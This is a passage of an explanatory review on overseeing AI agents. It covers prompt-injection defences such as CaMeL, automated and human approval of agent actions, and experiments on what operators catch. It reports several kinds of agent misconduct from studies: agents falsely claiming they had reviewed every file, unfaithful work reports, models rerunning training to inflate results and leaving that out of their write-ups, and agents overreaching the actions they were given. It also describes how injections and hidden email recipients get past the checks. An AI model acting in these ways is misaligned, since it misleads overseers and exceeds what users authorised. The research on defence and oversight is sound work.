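According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original evaluation showed that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. The other was arguably a scoring error, since the agent had only quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text.

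Later tests confirmed that CaMeL protects against attacks but found that it interferes with ordinary tasks more than earlier tests had shown. When Ma and Schmid ran it on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Part of the loss in performance comes from planning without seeing the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured this by turning off CaMeL's security rules and keeping only the division between the two models. On 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to add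 a description of the output's format to every tool.

The security rules also reduce how many tasks the agent completes. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with another when the rules were off, but only 37.5% with both when they were on. Some tasks are impossible under strict rules. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that is stored as a text file, the amount and the account number come from an untrusted source, so the interpreter blocks the payment.

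Writing the plan in advance provides much of the protection, even without these rules. Garby and colleagues counted 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so the plan alone was generally enough to stop it. The rules matter mainly for the other 47, where the plan already contains the kind of action the attacker wants.

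### Later versions

Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, recovers most of the lost tasks. It first tests its program on invented data so that it can correct mistakes before it touches anything real. The planning model can also mark a particular use of untrusted data as acceptable in advance, such as taking an account number from the bill the user named. Using GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking runs with its rules always on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were on a task in which the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The software cannot prevent this without refusing the task, because the user has asked it to trust the file.

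Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labelling, including one in the code that retries failed programs, which runs outside the interpreter and so isn't covered by its checks. For their own system, RANDORI, they wrote a computer-checked proof that untrusted data cannot influence protected actions unless the program explicitly allows it.

CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. One agent may treat text as untrusted data but then include it in a message to another agent, which treats the whole message as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL by itself, and 0% with the separate channels. On the professional tasks, the channels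 lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

An agent that works by looking at a screen is harder to protect because it normally chooses each click after seeing the result of the last. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a plan that covers every situation it expects, such as a cookie notice that may or may not appear. On 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five. An attacker can no longer add steps to the plan, but misleading content on the screen can still steer the agent into the wrong branch. The extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this.

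Foerster and colleagues note that a person could inspect or approve the whole plan, because it exists before the system acts. The operator would then make one decision instead of dozens. But their plans averaged 213 lines of code with about 40 branches, and few users could judge such a plan without a summary.

### A gate tested without a person

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a human approval gate on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. An agent proposes actions, and a separate layer of software allows, modifies or refuses them, or refers them to a person. In one test, the agent requested medium- and high-risk actions in a space the robot shared with people. The software blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval when the gate was on, but all of them went ahead when it was off.

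No person took part in the test. Qin and colleagues make clear that the simulation generated the approvals at random, so the test shows that the gate stays shut without an approval, but not whether an operator would approve the right actions. The design gives commands no path to the robot except through the gate, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software follows the design. On a real robot, engineers would also have to show that no other path exists.

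The same study illustrates why checking an action beforehand may not be enough. An action can start safely and become dangerous, for example when someone walks up to the arm. In the simulation, the software missed 38.7% of the violations that arose during an action. This is weak evidence about real robots, because Qin and colleagues set the chance of detection themselves, at an average of 60%. But the simulation does show that the gate can work perfectly before an action while the monitoring during it misses a large share of problems.

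If the control layer crashes, the robot stops. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can cause harm when timing matters. For example, a robot that freezes while holding a heavy object may be unsafe.

### An automated reviewer

The automated reviewer in Claude Code is an intermediate case. The software makes the agent wait for a decision, as it does with a permission prompt, but a language model makes the decision instead of a person.

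The software lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can usually reverse an edit. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to the reviewer.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the exact commands the agent is trying to run, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the file and web page contents because they might include an attacker's instructions. The reviewer therefore relies less on the agent's judgment than an operator who reads only the agent's account. In Anthropic's tests, adding the removed material made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses, but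 the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The review has two stages. First, the model gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step before it decides. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
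| Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic's own employees. The overreaching ones came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic generated the attempts to leak confidential data, many of which were disguised.

The second stage lets more dangerous actions through, but it also improves the system's ability to distinguish overreaching actions from ordinary ones. In signal detection terms, d′ rises from about 2.9 for the first stage alone to about 3.6 for the two together. If Anthropic had instead relaxed the first stage until it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, it would have caught only about 59% of the overreaching ones, compared with 83% for both stages. These figures are rough because the ordinary and overreaching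 actions came from different collections.

The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

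At these rates, the 10,000 requests in the earlier worked example, 10 of them dangerous, would result in about 40 mistaken refusals and fewer than two missed dangers. The hypothetical operator made about 500 mistaken refusals and missed four dangerous requests. A blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

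Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic later improved the reviewer using some of the attacks that the safety organisation Apollo Research had designed against it. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the reviewer also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to outsiders. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

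### The case for architecture

Instructions fail in ways that architectural limits do not. In 56 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the instruction was no longer in the model's input because the software had shortened the record of a long session. A better model would not fix this, because no model can follow an instruction it does not receive. A read-only account would still prevent the agent from changing data, however long the session lasted.

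Such limits still matter as models improve, because good results on known attacks are weak evidence about new ones. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark without CaMeL, while 36% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to large-scale tests in which attackers adapted to their target and had some success against every leading model. An account without permission to delete anything blocks deletions as reliably under a new attack as under an old one.

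A limit can also reduce how many decisions people have to make, as YoloFS did by making most mistakes reversible. A second barrier can save lives when the first fails. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, relied on software for protection that earlier models had provided in hardware.

These arguments seem decisive to me for actions that are irreversible and rarely necessary. For example, an agent that never needs to delete a live database should not have the password to do so.

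### What limits cost and how people undo them

Limits are harder to set on actions that an agent needs, because users will switch off a limit that blocks half of the useful work. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the task, and 14 let users write rules. None asked users to label data as trusted or untrusted. Wang and colleagues argue that people do not naturally think about the origins of data in the way such labels require. CaMeL's results suggest another reason, which is that the labels block many tasks.

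The same survey found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intentions, and Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that human involvement is indispensable. That finding is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's reviewer, which checks whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic had described the reviewer the month before, and by August it was the default for most individual subscribers.

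Limits also need maintenance, because someone has to write new rules for every new tool. Wang and colleagues cite a system that used a language model to generate safety rules and produced only 71% of the necessary ones. SecureClaw depends on a correct list of sensitive data, and when Ma and Schmid deliberately left items off it, more data leaked. Sandboxes also need a separate configuration for each new capability.

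Users often avoid this work by granting broad permissions. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything that a narrower rule blocks. Wang and colleagues add that permissions tend only to grow, because each click on "always allow" widens them and current products have no systematic way to narrow them. Claude Code ignores the broadest rules while the automated reviewer is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

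Even a system that can only propose actions, with no technical loopholes, can act through the people it advises. Software that recommends which benefit claims to investigate cannot open an investigation itself, but if caseworkers follow nearly every recommendation, its mistakes affect claimants almost as often as if it could. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the agent's proposals nearly always become actions. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and the fairly careful operator in the worked example would approve about 95%.

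An agent in a sandbox can ask its user to run a command outside it. If the user agrees without checking, the sandbox has not limited the agent's effect on the world. An architectural limit has to cover every way the agent can affect the world, including through an inattentive operator.

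## Experiments on what operators are shown

A limit on an agent's actions offers no protection if the operator approves whatever the agent proposes, so what the operator sees before approving matters. Agent products typically show a trace, a summary or both. Researchers test these displays by giving people an AI system's work, some of it wrong, and counting the errors they find. In the few studies of agents so far, better displays have made people more confident and perhaps quicker, but not clearly better at finding errors.

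### Errors that people missed with the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies done for Microsoft Research, with 12 participants each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

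In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could see the full trace and intervene at any time by editing the plan, taking over the browser or starting again. Of the 31 attempts that reached an answer, 16 came out wrong: 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 price comparisons.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log was a poor substitute for checking the cart, much like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command to close a valve rather than the valve's position.

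The price comparison task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right figure. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

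More detail would probably not have helped. Nine of the 12 participants found the trace too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Several had doubts about the agent's work but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested whether a shorter account would work better. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used three displays to judge finished tasks. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps. A *citation* display gave a written justification whose phrases linked to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available too.

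| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best on both counts, which suggests that it made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter. But each display came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so the best display was only six judgments ahead of the worst. People also spent about two minutes longer with the specification.

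Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it can show that the agent visited the right page without showing that it misread the page. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews similar shortcuts, in which people take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy and experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

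Hiding the process also caused problems. Some participants found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often when shown the specification than when shown the other displays.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

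The table gives the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

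The intervals for accuracy and time include zero, so chance could explain both differences. The interval for confidence only just excludes it.

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer rejections of correct answers. The published averages imply that participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the other interface, which lowered the false alarm rate from 8% to zero, and that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both, a catch rate of 54%.

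Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had added the ticks by hand to every requirement the trace recorded as met, whether or not it was, so they would have ticked the requirement for three items even though the cart held two.

The experiment may understate how much the interface can help, because participants were free to use the browser and many repeated the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either display. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use. The study did not test whether the extra confidence leads to worse decisions later.

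### When all the checks pass

A green tick from a software test can mislead in the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a *silent defect*, an error that the supplied checks did not detect. In the remaining two it had a *visible failure*, meaning that the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

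Participants caught 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They readily spotted the visible failures, but this is a weak comparison because they could not move on until the checks passed. After the silent-defect tasks, their average confidence that the code met every requirement was 4.1 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated it 4 or 5. The paper gives no separate confidence ratings for correct code or visible failures, so it is unclear whether participants were more confident when the code was right.

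In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up the charges on members' accounts, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

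Dissanayake and colleagues traced where participants' checking failed. In 40 cases, participants examined a risk specific to the task. In 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect, in 30 they understood it, and in 26 they fixed the code. The other two successes came by different routes. Checking failed most often at the first step, when participants had to think of what might be wrong. A display that only reports passed checks does not help them do that.

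The time people spent on a task was a better guide to whether they had resolved the defect than how confident they felt. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The six beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%. The rate also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall 39% would probably change with a different set of defects.

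A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

Operators who do not read the trace rely on the agent's final report, which often claims more than the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and state how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within the models' input limits. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

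By this lenient test, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 53% of those runs, the agent falsely reported a complete review. In another 27% it did not disclose the gap, and in about 20% it did. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

Reports from everyday work are also unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports by coding agents from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, the most common problem was overstated success. In one case, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got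 the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction for creating the tables. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described. Agents misreported their actions in 10.3% of these cases. Because the sample includes only failures that users complained about, this figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work overall.

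A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method for training AI. Neither came close to the human-designed method used for comparison. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. In its working record, Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns.

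Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups contained nothing directly untrue about the methods' novelty, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. An operator who checked each sentence for accuracy could still be misled. The missing facts were in the record of the work, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

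These failures can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent that misunderstands its task will repeat the misunderstanding in its report, just as the agent in the earlier example called a folder of contracts "temporary files". Training may make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues point out that a grader who credits an unchecked claim of success rewards the report instead of the work.

An agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial work. Because that sample is small, the true error rate for such admissions could still be as high as 16%, but an operator short of time has reason to check claims of success first.

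### Drawing the prompt from the action itself

The same weakness affects permission prompts. If the agent writes the text of the prompt, the operator approves a description that may not match the action. Payment law offers a model for solving this. European rules require a payment code to be tied to the amount and the payee, and require the payer to see both. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the idea to agents with a system called Agent Step-Up:

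1. The agent requests an action, such as sending an email, and may add an explanation.
2. A gateway on a separate computer turns the request into a fixed description that includes the recipients and all other details.
3. The gateway draws up the prompt from this description and shows it on the user's phone. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a code computed from the description. The gateway then carries out the stored action once.

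Like SecureClaw, described earlier, Agent Step-Up ties approval to the exact request. It also controls what the approver reads. In one test, the user wanted a report emailed to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an attacker's address without mentioning it. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's prompt, which listed both recipients.

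Across 23 harmful requests of eight kinds, the models' catch rate rose from 30% with the agent's description to 98% with the gateway's prompt. Their false alarm rate rose from zero to 16%, but mostly because the models refused requests that contained placeholder text instead of real message contents, rather than because they applied a stricter threshold. Without those refusals the rate would have been 2%. The extra information in the gateway's prompt clearly made a difference, since the models never caught a hidden recipient from the agent's description and always caught it from the gateway's prompt.

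Kodathala and colleagues tested language models and simulated approvers, not people, and state that neither is evidence about how people behave. When a simulated approver was programmed to compare the displayed action with the task, attacks in which the agent lied succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the prompt and 3% if the gateway did. When the approver was programmed to believe the agent's text wherever it appeared, these attacks succeeded 54% of the time in both cases. Removing the box containing the agent's explanation cut that to 5%. The language models did equally well with and without the box, but a hurried person might read only the explanation.

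Nor did the design prevent approval fatigue: flooding a simulated approver with requests still worked about half the time, despite limits on their number.

Tying approval to the exact action still fixes a defect in current software. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms in widely used agent frameworks and found that four allowed the action to change after approval. But an accurate prompt can omit information the operator needs. For the folder of contracts, it would show the exact path the agent wanted to delete, but not that the files inside were contracts.

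### Explanations and acceptance

Designers often add explanations to an AI's advice in the hope that people will accept good advice and reject bad advice, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes this approach from displays that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves. The difference matters because an explanation can persuade people even when the advice is wrong.

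*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in an experiment where some of the AI's advice was wrong. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice. Overall, appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each type of input.

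Explanations did not necessarily make people more discerning, according to the paper, even though they accepted more good advice and apparently no more bad advice. The experiment could have missed a small drop in overrides of bad advice, and such a drop could mean that people had simply become more willing to agree with the AI. Extra detail can make operators less likely to override bad advice, and the experiment did detect such a drop when the advice was split by type of input.

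Other experiments have been more encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, calls earlier results on AI-assisted decisions mixed. It cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when the AI was unreliable, and notes that people question a decision more when its visual and written explanations conflict. Results may differ because only some explanations give people something to check. A caseworker who reads that software flagged a benefit claim because the claimant had moved abroad can look up the address, but one who reads only "unusual pattern" has no specific fact to verify.

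In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the synthesis as a warning about poorly designed support. The experiments covered many kinds of AI help, so the average does not isolate the effect of explanations.

### Which display features have support

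The case for tying the approval prompt to the exact action is the strongest because it depends mainly on how the software works. If the gateway runs only the stored action, the agent cannot substitute another after approval, no matter who approves it. We don't yet know whether people read such prompts more carefully than the agent's own descriptions.

Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One preferred the specification because only it showed what the agent had been unable to find. But the final interface listed both assumptions and missing information and did not raise the rate at which participants caught errors, so the evidence supports these features more as aids to navigation than as safeguards.

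Software could also check the agent's report before the operator reads it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of what the agent did. On 419 real reports it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Passing such a check might give a report undeserved credibility, as a green tick does. The researchers did not test whether operators make better decisions with the detector's warnings, and the Microsoft results are a reason to test that before relying on them.

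The samples are too small to rule out useful improvements. In the last Microsoft study, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of about 35% to 72%. The interval would probably be wider if it accounted for each person judging several answers. A study would need roughly 140 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70%. *Looks Fine to Me* had more cases but tested no alternative display, and its participants were all aged 19 to 35. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more when the outcome mattered.

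## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

People usually spend a few seconds on a permission prompt, whereas someone checking an agent's finished work can spend ten minutes on it. In experiments with such prompts, participants have refused between a seventh and three quarters of the requests they should have refused.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test is a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it rather than on their own code. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving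 it did no damage.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

These counts suggest that people and an automated reviewer tend to miss the same dangerous commands. If their errors were independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, but they refused only 6, a shortfall that chance alone would rarely produce. The commands that got past the reviewer presumably looked more innocent to people too. If these testers had checked the commands the reviewer let through, 110 dangerous commands would have run instead of 116.

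### How far the set-up explains the result

There were so many testers that chance explains little of the low catch rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%). The set-up could explain more, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do real harm. But people probably take more care than usual when they are being evaluated.

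Anthropic's article calls the participants professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison quoted in a blog post the next day, calls them developers. The difference matters because someone who tests websites for a living may not recognise a dangerous shell command.

Each tester faced a single, obvious danger, so we can learn little from the test about subtler overreach. Anthropic says the reviewer's built-in instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, so the choice of commands may also have favoured the reviewer. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the article does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot check how many matched those instructions.

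None of this seems enough to explain a 75-percentage-point gap. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, but accepts that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. With the reviewer, 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

A more serious omission is the false alarm rate, which Anthropic does not report for the testers or the reviewer in this experiment. In Anthropic's March tests, an older version of the reviewer had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on different data, so it is unlikely that the reviewer did well here simply by blocking nearly everything. There is no such figure for the testers. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is how often Claude Code's users refuse prompts of any kind, their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.8. If they refused 0.5%, it was about 1.5, which would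 mean they recognised danger better than their catch rate suggests but were very reluctant to refuse.

In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the reviewer was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August result suggests that few people review prompts that carefully.

### Approval fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's catch rate did not change.

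This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

The missing false alarm rate matters here too, because a tester could approve a harmful command for different reasons. One who has stopped reading can no longer tell harmful commands from harmless ones, and fewer prompts might restore that ability. Another may still read but, after 50 harmless prompts, assume the next is probably harmless and need stronger evidence to refuse it. That tester would also refuse fewer harmless commands, and a rest would not necessarily help.

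People sometimes improve as a session goes on. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but the checks they made exposed the defects more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Permission prompts seldom provide such feedback, because an approved dangerous command may look like any other until the damage is discovered.

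Few other experiments have tested how the number of prompts affects an operator. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, but the fatigue curve comes from a simulation, and Turan names a study of real reviewers as the next step. More insistent warnings may help a little. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. After a one-time notice, 8.6% noticed something wrong, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them.

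### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

If repeated prompts wear people down, an obvious remedy is to let them decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or announcing the trip publicly.

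One group allowed or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
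|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who decided on every action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the required ones, nearly the same rates as the operator in the earlier worked example. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

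The result for automated review reflects the participants' decisions more than the reviewer's. The reviewer was a Claude model that had judged each action once before the study, and it could not block actions. It referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed: the airport ride and two routine deletions. Claude Code's reviewer does block actions, so this result is weak evidence of how well that reviewer would perform.

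Standing rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Across the group, there were 245 chances for overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these actions and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

Broad categories made firm rules difficult. A rule of "never" for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride the user had asked for. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate there. Participants did not know which actions the agent would attempt, however, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never" for that category alone, the group would have blocked about 54% of the overreach, as much as the group with automated review.

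It is less clear why people who had written "ask" approved so much. We would expect them to be more permissive, because the prompts went only to people who had not already ruled an action out. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% includes everything that the "never" rules blocked. Some participants also departed from their earlier answers. Yan had asked them about similar actions before the task, and those who had answered "never" later approved such an action in 24 of the 56 cases where they received a prompt about one.

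Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted any action beyond the task as overreach, even if the participant didn't object to it, and a person offered a lounge pass may decide they want it. The catch rate in this study therefore partly measures people's preferences. Participants also lost no real money or privacy by approving an action.

Yan at first assigned participants to the three groups at random, but the standing rules group was too small, so Yan later recruited 19 of its 35 members specifically for it. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the standing rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 40 points. The later recruitment did not create this difference, which was 20 points in the full sample. The difference between the standing rules and automated review groups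 is less certain, because in the full sample it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including those who had blocked the least.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

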